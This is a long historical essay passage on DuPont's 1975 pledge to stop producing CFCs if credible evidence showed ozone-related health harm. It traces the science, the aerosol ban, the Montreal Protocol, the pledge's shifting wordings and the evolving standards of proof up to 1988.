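# DuPont's 1975 pledge to stop making CFCs if harm were shown

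## CFCs, the ozone layer and DuPont, 1930 to 1996

In 1974 and 1975 DuPont, an American chemical company and the world's largest maker of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), publicly pledged to stop making them if credible evidence showed that they harmed health by thinning the ozone layer. CFCs are stable, chlorine-containing gases that DuPont sold under the trade name Freon for use in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. The ozone layer is in the stratosphere, the part of the atmosphere above the weather, where ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule, blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. In February 1988 three US senators asked DuPont to keep its pledge. The company refused on 4 March, but on 24 March it announced that it would end production.

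A conditional pledge is a company's public statement that it will do something costly if a stated condition is met. Artificial intelligence developers now publish such pledges, with a dangerous level of ability in a model as the condition. DuPont's 1975 pledge is useful to study because it has already run its full course.

### What CFCs are and what people used them for

A CFC molecule has one or more carbon atoms bonded to chlorine and fluorine atoms. The two most commercially important were CFC-11, with three chlorine atoms and one fluorine, and CFC-12, with two of each. CFCs were invented in General Motors' laboratories, and DuPont's *Freon-Geschichte* (1999), a company history in German, dates the invention to 1929. According to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, the refrigerants then on the market were flammable, corrosive or poisonous, sometimes fatally. CFCs were non-toxic and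 fairly cheap to make. Sales of Freon 12 passed a million pounds in 1931, according to Salem Press, and by 1938 Freon had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market. Refrigerators spread quickly after the war, and 35 million American households had one by 1950 and 51 million by 1960.

Manufacturers later used CFCs to blow foam insulation, clean metal parts in electronics factories, and cool cars and houses. By the 1970s the biggest use was in spray cans, where CFCs were the propellant that pushed out products such as hairspray and deodorant. Visionlearning gives annual sales of 2.3 billion CFC-powered cans by 1968, which looks high if it refers to the United States alone. In 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a federal regulator, put annual US sales of all spray cans at 2.4 billion and expected a ban on CFC propellants to affect only a third to a half of them.

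American factories made an estimated 737 million pounds of CFCs in 1975, according to Russell Train, then head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In *Statement at a Public Meeting on Chlorofluorocarbons*, Train (1976) also put the US share of CFC-11 and CFC-12 output at about 40 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for Western Europe and 11 per cent for Eastern Europe.

### How CFCs destroy ozone

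CFCs are safe to have in a kitchen because they hardly react with anything. The case against them starts from the same property. In the early 1970s James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented an instrument for measuring traces of CFCs in air, worked out that nearly all of the gas ever released was still in the atmosphere. In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California at Irvine, published a paper in *Nature* on where it would end up. Their theory goes like this:

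1. Nothing near the ground removes CFCs. They barely dissolve in water, so rain does not wash them out, and the sunlight that reaches the lower atmosphere passes through them without breaking them. Molina and Rowland calculated that they would last 40 to 150 years.
2. Slow mixing of the air carries them up into the stratosphere. At heights of 20 to 40 kilometres they meet short-wave ultraviolet light that never reaches the ground, and this light splits off a chlorine atom.
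3. The chlorine atom pulls one oxygen atom off an ozone molecule, which leaves ordinary oxygen: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine atom is free again and goes back to step 3.

Together, steps 3 and 4 turn one ozone molecule and one loose oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine unchanged. Because the chlorine acts as a catalyst, a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. Rowland predicted that a single chlorine atom could remove thousands of ozone molecules, as Science News reported in *Freon* (1974). The chain ends when the chlorine atom picks up a hydrogen atom, mostly from methane, and becomes hydrogen chloride, which can drift down and leave the atmosphere in rain. But hydroxyl, another reactive molecule, may react with the hydrogen chloride first and free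 the chlorine again.

A thinner ozone layer lets more ultraviolet light reach the ground. EPA's *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone* (1993) lists effects including more skin cancer and cataracts, weaker immune systems, and damage to crops and aquatic life.

The theory was a problem for anyone who wanted to wait for proof, because the gas takes time to rise and its full effect comes well after its release. Molina and Rowland warned that any ozone loss big enough to observe would probably keep growing for some time, and that recovery might take about as long as the gases last, even if factories cut production. This delay between releasing a substance and being able to measure its harm is usually called latency. Their 1974 paper contained no measurements of ozone loss, and its whole argument was a calculation based on laboratory reaction rates and a simple model of how air mixes vertically.

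### DuPont's position and Irving Shapiro's policy

DuPont had more to lose than any other producer. In the mid-1970s it held more than half of US capacity to make CFCs and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a study of the company's strategy on CFC regulation. DuPont officials gave interviews and information for the study. The two shares are consistent with Train's figures, since a little over half of 40 per cent is a little over a fifth. CFCs were a bulk commodity, and the largest plants could make them most cheaply. They were expensive to ship relative to their price, so companies built plants near their big markets and competed mostly within a region. In 1978 DuPont had four American competitors: Allied Chemical, Kaiser Aluminum and Chemical, Pennwalt and Racon. By 1988 its CFC sales were $600 million a year, according to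 *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* in the Los Angeles Times.

DuPont had looked into the fate of CFCs before Molina and Rowland did. In 1972 it invited CFC makers from around the world to a panel on the subject, writing that the world was venting nearly a billion pounds of fluorocarbons a year and that it would be prudent to investigate the effects on plants and animals. Nineteen companies then set up a joint research fund, which eventually paid out at least $20 million (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018, *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*).

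Irving Shapiro became chairman and chief executive of DuPont in 1974, the same year as the *Nature* paper. He was a lawyer and, by Maxwell and Briscoe's account, the first chairman from outside the du Pont family. He believed the board had chosen him largely for his experience of dealing with government. The chemical industry usually opposed environmental laws in public and lobbied against them in private. Shapiro thought this was self-defeating, and wanted DuPont to take part in the discussions while officials and legislators were still writing the rules.

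Shapiro's best-known application of the policy was to the Toxic Substances Control Act, which did not directly concern CFCs and made companies test new chemicals at their own expense before selling them. In 1976 he told Richard Heckert, a senior vice-president who would be chairman by 1988, to work with Congress and EPA on drafts of the act. Shapiro later called the result "a lot better than it would have been" if the industry had fought it to the end. In 1980 DuPont broke with its trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, to endorse a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites.

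At the same time, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, DuPont fought rules on its own products. Raymond McCarthy, a DuPont vice-president, told Congress in 1974 that the ozone theory was "purely speculative", and in 1975 the company placed full-page advertisements in the *New York Times* and other dailies, according to Multinational Monitor (1990), a magazine critical of large corporations. DuPont asked legislators and regulators to wait two or three years while research settled the matter. A company spokesman estimated that industries relying on CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the US economy and employed over 200,000 people. DuPont's pledge to stop making CFCs if harm were shown was part of this campaign.

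### The aerosol ban

In 1975, before the federal government had regulated CFCs, Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would drop them from its spray cans. Other consumer companies followed, putting as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. Oregon banned CFC sprays and New York State required warning labels. In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the US government, reported that CFCs reach the stratosphere and deplete ozone, and regulators began work on a national rule.

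On 17 March 1978, EPA, the CPSC and the Food and Drug Administration, which regulated deodorants and hairsprays, banned CFCs as propellants in all but essential products. EPA acted under the Toxic Substances Control Act, which Heckert had helped to draft. The ban took effect in three stages, according to EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978). Producers had to stop making CFCs for most sprays on 15 October 1978, manufacturers had to stop filling cans with them on 15 December, and interstate shipment of the remaining stock ended on 15 April 1979. The exemptions included asthma inhalers and some sprays for aircraft maintenance and for cleaning electrical equipment.

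CFC releases from sprays had already fallen from 511 million pounds in 1973 to about 300 million in 1977. The American ban on CFC sprays cut the remaining use by roughly 95 per cent, and EPA credits it with eliminating nearly half of all US consumption. The ban did not cover refrigeration, foams or solvents. Those uses grew, and by 1985 Americans were using more CFCs than they had before 1974. Most European governments declined to follow the ban, and European producers went on selling CFCs for spray cans.

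In 1980 EPA proposed extending its CFC controls to the remaining uses. DuPont helped organise the opposition through the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of producers and industrial users. The group, later renamed the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy (2002), dates its founding to the same year. The proposal stalled in the early 1980s because public interest had faded, new estimates of the damage were lower, and the Reagan administration was reluctant to add regulation.

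### The Montreal Protocol

In May 1985 scientists of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica had been falling sharply every southern spring since at least 1981. The press soon called it the ozone hole. No model had predicted it. Two months earlier governments had signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to research and co-operation on the ozone layer but set no limits on any chemical. A second treaty under the convention, the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer, set limits. Delegates adopted it on 16 September 1987. The Alliance and DuPont Canada attended as observers, as did Greenpeace and other environmental groups, according to the conference's Final Act, which the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) published with its *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987). Counts of the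 first signatories differ slightly: EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) lists the United States and 22 other countries, while Andersen and colleagues give 24 nations and the European Commission.

The original text, which the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office printed as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), works by steps from a baseline. Each country took its 1986 production and consumption of the main CFCs, weighted by how much ozone each one destroys, and agreed to the following:

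- From mid-1989, no more than the 1986 level.
- From July 1993, no more than 80 per cent of it.
- From July 1998, no more than 50 per cent, unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing at least two-thirds of consumption, voted otherwise.

Producing countries could exceed the production limits by 10 to 15 per cent for certain purposes, chiefly to supply developing countries. Developing countries with low consumption could delay every step by ten years. Parties had to ban CFC imports from countries that stayed outside the treaty, which gave those countries a reason to join. The parties agreed to review the limits from 1990 onwards in light of new science, and could tighten them by vote if they could not reach consensus.

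DuPont had supported the Montreal Protocol, and in March 1988, a few months after the treaty's adoption, the company announced that it would gradually phase out its own CFC production. The announcement gave no timetable, as the Los Angeles Times noted in *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*. The parties to the treaty soon used their power to tighten it. In London in June 1990 they replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete end to CFC production by 2000, and they set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the change. In Copenhagen in November 1992 they brought the date forward to 1 January 1996, again with an exception for essential uses.

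DuPont's own end date also changed. In October 1991, after UN scientific bodies found ozone falling faster than expected, the company moved the date up to 1996, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991). In March 1993 it moved the date up again, to the end of 1994. At the Clinton administration's request, it then agreed to keep making CFC refrigerants until the end of 1995, as Roberts (1994) reported in the trade paper *Supermarket News*. Developing countries had until 2010, when all parties ended CFC production and consumption, according to UNEP's *Ozone Timeline*.

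### Chronology

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their theory of ozone depletion in *Nature* |
| 1975 | DuPont runs full-page newspaper advertisements on CFCs |
| 17 March 1978 | US agencies ban CFC propellants in all but essential spray products, with effect in stages from 15 October |
| 1980 | CFC producers and users found the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy |
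| May 1985 | British Antarctic Survey scientists report the ozone hole |
| 16 September 1987 | Delegates adopt the Montreal Protocol, which enters into force on 1 January 1989 |
| 24 March 1988 | DuPont announces a phase-out of CFCs |
| 29 June 1990 | In London, the parties to the Protocol agree to end CFC production by 2000 |
| 25 November 1992 | In Copenhagen, they bring the date forward to 1 January 1996 |
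| End of 1995 | Developed countries end CFC production, essential uses aside |

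## What DuPont promised in 1974 and 1975

DuPont had to defend CFCs in Washington within six months of Molina and Rowland's paper. In November 1974 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, petitioned the CPSC for an immediate ban on CFC spray cans. Environmental Law Reporter's *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (1975) summarizes the case against CFCs that winter. Michael McElroy of Harvard had calculated that if CFC use continued at the current rate, the ozone layer would thin by 10 per cent within fifteen years, raising skin cancer by 20 per cent. Donald Hunten, a physicist who had chaired a National Academy of Sciences panel on the subject, thought it "obvious" that companies should stop making the propellants.

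A House subcommittee held hearings on CFCs on 11 and 12 December 1974. *DuPont's Duplicity* (Moore, 1990), a hostile account of the company, quotes McCarthy's "purely speculative" remark to Congress as continuing "with no concrete evidence having been developed to support it". Some writers date DuPont's pledge to 1974 because of this testimony. Others date it to 1975, also with good reason. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce published the record of its hearings, *Fluorocarbons, impact on health and environment*, in 1975. DuPont also printed the pledge that year, in its *Management Bulletin* in February and in the *New York Times* on 30 June. When Heckert restated the pledge in 1988, he called it a "1975 commitment".

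### The wordings side by side

The February text appears in *Biospheric Stability and the Stratosphere* (1975), an editorial signed "N. P." in the journal *Environmental Conservation*. The June text appears in Lubkin's *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere* (1975), an article in the magazine *Physics Today*. Neither article mentions the House hearing. The February text may repeat what McCarthy told the subcommittee two months earlier, but his exact words on this point are unconfirmed.

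DuPont's language softened in 1976, when Richard Ward, a DuPont research associate, gave a talk to the cosmetics trade. In the talk, printed in the trade journal *Perfumer and Flavorist* as *The Future of Fluorocarbons*, Ward spoke of restricting products and did not mention stopping production. Heckert's sentence of 4 March 1988 appears in *Du Pont*, a position paper that Greenpeace (1997) wrote against the company.

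| Text | What DuPont would do | Evidence | Harm | Compounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Management Bulletin*, February 1975 | "stop production" | "creditable scientific data" | "a threat to health" | "any fluorocarbons" that the data implicate |
| *New York Times* advertisement, 30 June 1975 | "prepared to stop production" | "reputable evidence" | "a health hazard through depletion of the ozone layer" | "the offending compounds" |
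| Ward's talk, 1976 | have alternatives ready | "creditable scientific evidence" | not stated | "existing products" |
| Heckert's letter, 4 March 1988 | "stop production" | not stated | "a threat to health" | "fully halogenated chlorofluorocarbons" |

A fifth wording in circulation is probably a mistake. Maxwell and Briscoe quote DuPont officials as pledging to cease production if "credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment", citing Lubkin's article. The article does not contain those words. It quotes the pledge only once, from the advertisement, and that quotation mentions health but not the environment.

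### Reading the clauses

The verb is weaker in the advertisement than in the bulletin, because "prepared to stop" describes DuPont's readiness rather than what it will do. The bulletin's exact verb is uncertain, though. The editorial says that DuPont "has undertaken" to stop and replaces DuPont's own verb with a bracketed "to", so the original could have read "will stop" or something more guarded.

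The evidence clause, by contrast, became looser. "Creditable scientific data" suggests measurements, while "reputable evidence" could also cover other evidence, such as a calculation endorsed by a respected body. But the June 1975 advertisement then removed most of this latitude by saying that there was "no experimental evidence" that Freon had depleted the ozone layer and that it would take three years to develop "definitive information". It described the evidence in three ways without saying which would make DuPont stop, so the pledge was ambiguous from the day it was published.

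Both 1975 texts cover only harm to human health. The advertisement is narrower because it requires evidence that CFCs deplete ozone and that the depletion endangers health. The bulletin refers to compounds that "cannot be used without a threat to health", which, taken literally, lets a company go on producing a gas that has even one safe use. In June 1975 a federal task force on the stratosphere suggested this kind of exception for topping up existing refrigerators and for sealed systems that recycle the gas. I doubt that DuPont drafted the phrase with such exceptions in mind, but it could have used the wording to make a respectable argument for them.

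DuPont offered to stop making whichever compounds turned out to be harmful, which left it free to sell the rest. In 1976 Ward described work on two substitutes, FC-22 and FC-142b. Both contain hydrogen, so hydroxyl in the lower atmosphere breaks down much of the gas before it can reach the stratosphere. Thirteen years after the advertisement, Heckert used the term "fully halogenated", which describes compounds in which chlorine or fluorine has replaced every hydrogen atom. The term covers CFC-11 and CFC-12 but not the two substitutes. Moore puts the ozone damage from CFC-22 (the same compound as FC-22) at up to 95 per cent less than from CFC-11 or CFC-12, but objects that it still depletes ozone. Heckert's narrower term is consistent with the 1975 texts if that smaller damage does not count as a threat to health.

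None of the texts includes a deadline, a judge of the evidence or a named study. DuPont could easily have included all three, as the federal task force did in the same month. The task force said that if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the task force's assessment in a study due in 1976, agencies should start writing rules, and restrictions could reasonably take effect by January 1978. A pledge by DuPont to stop if the Academy found a hazard would have been much easier to check.

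### What the advertisement was for

DuPont published the advertisement on 30 June 1975, twelve days after Johnson Wax's announcement, when CFC use was falling. According to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays Timing the Phaseout*, worldwide use had grown by about 10 per cent a year through 1974, then fell by about 15 per cent from 1974 to 1975 after bad publicity. The whole fall was in the United States, where in February 1975 a character in the television comedy *All in the Family* had called his wife's hairspray can a killer in front of 43 million viewers.

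The advertisement took up almost a full page. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, by EIA, a group that campaigns against environmental crime, quotes what is probably the same advertisement. In the headline, DuPont told readers that they wanted the ozone question answered "One Way or Another", and that it did too. The text continued, "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed."

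DuPont wanted regulators to wait for research to establish the facts. It argued in the advertisement that even if the theory was right, "no significant effect will occur during the three years needed to develop definitive information". This was probably true, but it did not answer the objection, because the effect was delayed and most of the harm from gas released between 1975 and 1978 would come after 1978. According to Lubkin's article, average ozone would keep falling for ten years or more after all releases ended.

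Ward made the argument in full a year later. He reported a calculation that waiting until 1978, instead of acting at once, would deplete the ozone layer by an extra 0.5 per cent, with the loss peaking in the mid-1980s and the layer then recovering. American spray cans alone would account for just over 0.1 per cent. Ozone is naturally thinner towards the equator, and Ward said that a loss of that size was like moving about eight miles south. Independent scientists also thought a short delay would do little harm. A committee of the National Research Council, the Academy's research arm, later recommended waiting no more than two years, and TIME's *Environment Ozone Alert* put the added depletion at no more than a sixth of 1 per cent.

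So DuPont had a reasonable case for some delay. Its timetable and the task force's were only about six months apart, and they disagreed more about what should happen if the research was inconclusive. The task force put the burden of proof on manufacturers, saying restrictions would be necessary "unless new scientific evidence is found to remove the cause for concern". DuPont's pledge put it on critics, since production would continue until somebody showed harm. Ward said the industry supported federal legislation on the same principle, which would require regulators to find probable harm before restricting anything. The agencies banned most CFC sprays in March 1978, two years and nine months after the advertisement, so DuPont got nearly all the time it had asked for on sprays.

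DuPont also pointed to the money it was spending on research. The nineteen manufacturers' joint research program now ran under the Manufacturing Chemists Association, and Frank Bower of DuPont headed the panel that oversaw it. Lubkin puts the program's commitments at $1 million to $1.2 million by the end of 1975, with slightly more in each of the next two years. Ward gives slightly higher figures of over $1.5 million for 1975 and more than $5 million over three years. The federal government was spending $14.2 million on related stratospheric research in the 1975 fiscal year. The industry's program was useful and included flights and laboratory work on the disputed reactions, but its funding was about a tenth of the federal total.

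The campaign also warned about $8 billion and 200,000 jobs and predicted massive economic dislocation, according to Environmental Law Reporter. Those figures covered every business that relied on CFCs, many of which could switch, so they were a poor measure of how many jobs a ban would have eliminated. By 1976, Ward reported that DuPont had successfully made all the major aerosol products with the substitute propellants, though one propellant was flammable and some tests were still running. CFCs were harder to replace in refrigeration, so the warning had more force there.

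### Promise, intention, prediction or bargaining move

People who later argued about whether DuPont had kept its word were often arguing about what kind of statement it had made. Suppose the evidence arrives and the company goes on making CFCs. What has gone wrong depends on the kind of statement:

- A promise creates an obligation to somebody. The speaker can't cancel it by changing his mind, and if he fails to perform he has wronged the people he promised.
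- A statement of present intention reports what the speaker now plans to do. It is honest if he really has the plan when he speaks. He can drop it later, though he may owe a warning to anyone who relied on it.
- A prediction says what will happen. If it doesn't happen, the speaker was mistaken.
- A bargaining move offers one thing in order to get another. If the other side turns down the terms, the offer lapses.

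The advertisement stated an intention, since "we are prepared" is in the present tense and describes DuPont in June 1975. Some evidence suggests the intention was real. Ward called the search for substitutes a contingency plan and said that waiting until the last minute served nobody well. He also told his audience that there was no good reason yet to move away from CFC-11 and CFC-12, which is consistent with DuPont having a plan it did not expect to need.

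DuPont forecast that further study would reduce the predicted ozone depletion, not that it would stop making CFCs. Ward expected newly recognised reactions involving chlorine nitrate to lower the estimates further. This view had some basis. Lubkin records that one revised reaction rate had raised the predicted depletion by a factor of about 1.4 and two others had lowered it by a factor of about two, while Rowland stood by his estimate of 7 to 13 per cent. But the pledge is a weaker signal because DuPont thought its condition was unlikely to be met, which lowered the expected cost of making it.

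The pledge makes most sense as a bargaining move when read alongside DuPont's request for time. A regulator who believed it had less reason to hurry, since DuPont would stop making CFCs on its own if research showed harm. But the advertisement did not make the pledge conditional on regulators waiting. If it had, DuPont could have argued after the 1978 spray ban that the government had refused the deal and the pledge no longer applied. Heckert did not argue this in 1988. He wrote that DuPont "stands by" its commitment, which implies that he accepted it as a promise.

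I think DuPont was trying to gain time in 1975 and phrased its statement as an intention, but by 1988 it had accepted that the statement was a promise. In July 1988, however, the Los Angeles Times' *Ozone Warning* reported that DuPont had "promised for the first time" that March to phase out CFCs, which implies that it had made no earlier promise, or at least no unconditional one. Whether the 1975 statement could legally bind DuPont is a separate question from whether it was a promise.

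### How critics took it

The editorial in *Environmental Conservation* took DuPont at its word, citing the February pledge as a sign that people now recognised the threat so widely that production might soon cease. It objected that the pledge covered human health but not the other living things on which people depend. It also called for a policy of "guilty until proven innocent", and described it as frightening that interested parties were suggesting the reverse. Rowland made a similar point about the industry's demand for proof. He said the manufacturers also had a hypothesis, that releasing CFCs was safe, and had no data for it.

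The charge of bad faith rests partly on a quotation that may not be DuPont's. Greenpeace's paper contrasts the advertisement with the 16 July 1975 issue of a trade magazine it calls *Chemical Weekly*. According to the paper, the chairman of DuPont's board described the ozone theory in that issue as "a science fiction tale", "a load of rubbish" and "utter nonsense". The chairman at the time was Irving Shapiro. If he said this, he was contemptuous of a theory that, two weeks earlier, his company had told the public it took seriously.

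The attribution is doubtful. Greenpeace published it 22 years after the event, and the American trade magazine of the period was called *Chemical Week*. EIA attributes a similar phrase, "pure science fiction", to an unnamed senior DuPont official. The words sound more British than American, and may belong to Richard Scorer, a British scientist who publicly attacked the ozone theory in 1975. They would be out of character for Shapiro, who wanted DuPont to work with regulators. The original article has not turned up, so the attribution is unverified. McCarthy's testimony, which is much milder, is better evidence of what DuPont thought of the theory.

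## What would have counted as proof of harm, and who decided

DuPont's condition required evidence that CFCs thinned the ozone layer and that a thinner layer endangered health. Scientists had mostly settled the question of health by the time of the pledge. *Fluorocarbons and the Environment* (1975), a report by the Federal Task Force on Inadvertent Modification of the Stratosphere, set out the medical case in the same month as DuPont's advertisement. The common kinds of skin cancer, about 1 per cent of which are fatal, double in frequency with every 8 to 11 degrees of latitude towards the equator, and ultraviolet light causes skin cancer in laboratory animals. The task force estimated that each 1 per cent of ozone lost would add about 6,000 cases a year (range 2,100 to 15,000) to the existing 300,000 in the United States.

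So the argument over DuPont's condition was nearly all about ozone. A fair reader could have set the standard of evidence, meaning how strong the evidence had to be, at any of these levels:

- The theory standard asks for a sound account of how CFCs destroy ozone, with laboratory experiments to support it.
- The forecast standard asks for a credible model calculation that continued releases will cause a serious loss.
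- The measurement standard asks for an observed fall in ozone that scientists can trace to CFCs and not to the sun, the weather or chance.

DuPont's advertisement left open whether a forecast of harm would be enough or harm had to be measured. The choice mattered because the evidence met the forecast standard more than ten years before it met the measurement standard.

| Date | Evidence | Standard met | DuPont's position |
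|---|---|---|---|
| June 1975 | Task force forecasts an eventual loss of about 7% | Theory, and arguably forecast | Three more years of research needed |
| September 1976 | National Academy of Sciences forecasts 2–20%, most likely 7% | Forecast | Further study will lower the estimates |
| 1979 | Academy forecasts about 16% | Forecast | Opposes extending controls beyond spray cans (1980) |
| 1981 to 1984 | Forecasts fall to 5–7%, then 2–4% | Theory; forecast in doubt | New rules should await research |
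| May 1985 | British scientists report the ozone hole | Measured loss, cause unknown | "No immediate hazard", but prudent to limit emissions (September 1986) |
| September to November 1987 | Aircraft find chlorine monoxide inside the hole | Measurement, over Antarctica | Declines to stop production (4 March 1988) |
| 15 March 1988 | Ozone Trends Panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere | Measurement, with cautious attribution to CFCs | Announces a phase-out (24 March) |

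### The theory and the first forecasts

The evidence met the theory standard within a year of Molina and Rowland's paper. Schulz (1975), in *Synthetics, Latent Risks and Governmental Response*, reported that air sampling had confirmed every step in the theory except two: that ultraviolet light splits chlorine off CFCs in the stratosphere, and that the chlorine had already destroyed a substantial amount of ozone. Laboratory experiments supported both. The task force added that nobody had seriously challenged the theory. It said the theory would be undermined if scientists found an unknown process that removes chlorine from the stratosphere, or a natural source of chlorine large enough to swamp the contribution from CFCs. The measurement it most wanted was of chlorine atoms or chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere.

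Several scientists working independently made the 1975 forecasts, and their results agreed to within a factor of two. CFCs had probably already destroyed between 0.5 and 1 per cent of the ozone. If releases continued at the 1972 rate, the loss would reach about 7 per cent after several decades. At 6,000 cases for each 1 per cent of ozone lost, that would mean about 42,000 extra skin cancers a year in the United States, though the task force expected cases to rise more than proportionally as ozone loss increased.

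In September 1976 the National Academy of Sciences reached the same best estimate, with a range from 2 to 20 per cent. Its committee saw no need for immediate regulation but called selective regulation "almost certain to be necessary at some time", as Resources reported. In 1979 the Academy raised its forecast to 16.5 per cent and its estimate of the loss to date to 2.1 per cent. If DuPont's condition was a forecast of serious harm by a respected scientific body, the Academy's 1976 forecast met it, and the 1979 forecast met it by a wide margin.

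Nobody had measured a loss of ozone, and by the estimates of the time nobody was likely to for decades. Ozone over a given place in the middle latitudes varies by 5 to 10 per cent from day to day and by 25 per cent between seasons. Over the northern hemisphere it had risen by 5 to 10 per cent between 1955 and 1970, probably for natural reasons. The task force thought that average ozone would have to fall by 5 to 10 per cent, and stay down for several years, before anyone could attribute the loss to human activity with reasonable confidence. The Academy expected CFCs to cause a loss of only 3.5 per cent after 50 years. By these estimates, a company that insisted on measured loss in 1976 would have had to wait until after 2026.

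### When the forecasts fell

DuPont's best defence of its conduct between 1979 and 1985 is that forecasts of ozone loss fell. The Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (October 1981) reviewed the science for a United Nations committee, and was the work of the research panel that the CFC manufacturers funded. Models that had given a loss of 16.5 per cent two years earlier now gave 5 to 7 per cent for releases held at the level of the mid-1970s. The main reason was that laboratories had remeasured several reactions that remove hydroxyl and found them faster than the Academy had assumed. With less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere, more of the chlorine remains in hydrogen chloride. Some of the new rates fell well outside the error ranges that the Academy had published in 1979.

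The forecasts of ozone loss then fell further. Maxwell and Briscoe report that the Academy's 1982 and 1983 studies predicted a loss of 2 to 4 per cent. A chronology by the New Jersey Institute of Technology gives 5 to 9 per cent for the Academy's March 1982 report, so the lower range probably comes from the later study.

This is a serious point in DuPont's favour. A company that had closed its plants because of the 1979 forecast would have seen the predicted ozone loss fall by three quarters or more within five years, and could reasonably have felt misled. But the defence has two weaknesses. First, the lower forecasts still implied harm. By the task force's ratio, a loss of 2 to 4 per cent would mean 12,000 to 24,000 extra skin cancers a year in one country. The manufacturers said the ratio clearly overestimated the effect, but they accepted that most of these cancers are related to sunlight.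 The pledge referred to a health hazard and set no minimum size for it.

The other weakness is that the unstable forecasts could have been too low as well as too high. New rates had cut the estimate by a factor of three in two years, and newer ones could raise it again. The manufacturers' panel itself warned that it expected further changes "in either direction". DuPont took the fall in the estimate as a reason to wait, but it could as easily have concluded that nobody knew how much ozone its CFCs were destroying.

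The 1981 review also contains the clearest account of what the industry would accept. Statisticians at the University of Wisconsin, Princeton and DuPont had each searched the ground-based ozone records for the 1970s and found increases of 0.8, 1.7 and 1.0 per cent, none clearly different from zero. They also reported that they could now detect a change as small as 1 to 2 per cent over a decade, far below the task force's 5 to 10 per cent. The Chemical Manufacturers Association called this "an early warning system" and argued that regulators could therefore wait until either the theory was good enough for confident predictions or measurements showed a significant fall in ozone.

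These tests could be applied, unlike anything DuPont had offered in 1975. The prediction test was hard to pass, though, because the list of missing measurements kept changing. By 1981 several groups had measured chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere, which was the measurement the task force had wanted most. The industry panel now pointed to three other compounds that nobody had measured there, and to disagreements between the models and the observations. Some of those disagreements were real and important. Measurements of ethane, which reacts quickly with chlorine, implied only a third as much free chlorine in the lower stratosphere as the models calculated. Still, any model of the atmosphere will disagree with some observation, and the manufacturers did not say how much disagreement they would accept.

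### The ozone hole and DuPont's 1986 review

Until May 1985, scientists had a theory and forecasts of ozone loss but had not observed any. That month a British report documented a loss, and scientists argued over whether chlorine or some natural movement of air had caused it. The discovery did not meet the measurement standard because nobody had traced the loss to CFCs, but it showed that the models DuPont had found reassuring were missing something large.

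In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began a systematic review. Joe Steed was a chemical physicist and the Freon division's environmental manager, and Mack McFarland was an atmospheric scientist hired in the early 1980s. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, production data prompted the review as much as chemistry did. CFC uses not covered by the spray ban were growing by several percentage points a year and looked likely to keep growing indefinitely. Steed and McFarland ran models like those in a 1985 assessment by the World Meteorological Organization, a UN agency, and found that growing production would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. They concluded that the world should hold production at its existing level, and senior management agreed.

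DuPont announced the change in September 1986, in a statement signed by Joseph Glas, the director of the Freon division. He gave a milder version of the finding, stating that the models predicted significant depletion at high sustained growth rates, meaning rates that would take emissions to three to five times their current level. At 3 per cent growth a year, emissions triple in 37 years and reach five times their starting level in 54, so the "high" case was roughly what would happen if the growth DuPont was seeing continued.

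Glas wrote that current emissions posed no immediate hazard and that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. He did not mention Antarctica or the 1975 pledge. *Environmental Conservation*, the journal that printed Glas's statement, added a footnote referring readers to a comment by Rowland and a statement by the American expedition studying the ozone hole.

In 1975 DuPont had expected answers within three years, but Glas now thought that resolving the main uncertainties could take decades. Since scientists could not specify a safe rate of growth, he concluded that it would be "prudent to limit worldwide emissions" in the meantime. DuPont had thus accepted its critics' rule that the seller has to show a product is safe, but only for growth in production, and it still required proof of harm before it would stop existing production.

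### The measurements of 1987 and 1988

On 16 September 1987, a research aircraft flew from Punta Arenas, Chile, into the ozone hole with instruments built to detect chlorine monoxide, the direct product of chlorine's attack on ozone. Data from James Anderson of Harvard showed that chlorine monoxide rose to about 500 times its normal level as the plane entered the hole, while ozone fell sharply, according to C&EN (1988), a chemistry news magazine. The expedition named chlorine chemicals as the main cause of the ozone loss in October, and a scientific conference confirmed the finding in November, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. The evidence for Antarctica met the measurement standard before the end of 1987.

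Few people live in Antarctica, though, and DuPont's condition was about human health. The Ozone Trends Panel supplied the evidence for populated regions. NASA had set it up in October 1986 with other American and UN agencies, and it drew on more than 100 scientists. Satellite data seemed to show ozone falling by about 1 per cent a year across the world. The panel reanalysed nearly all the raw records rather than relying on published results.

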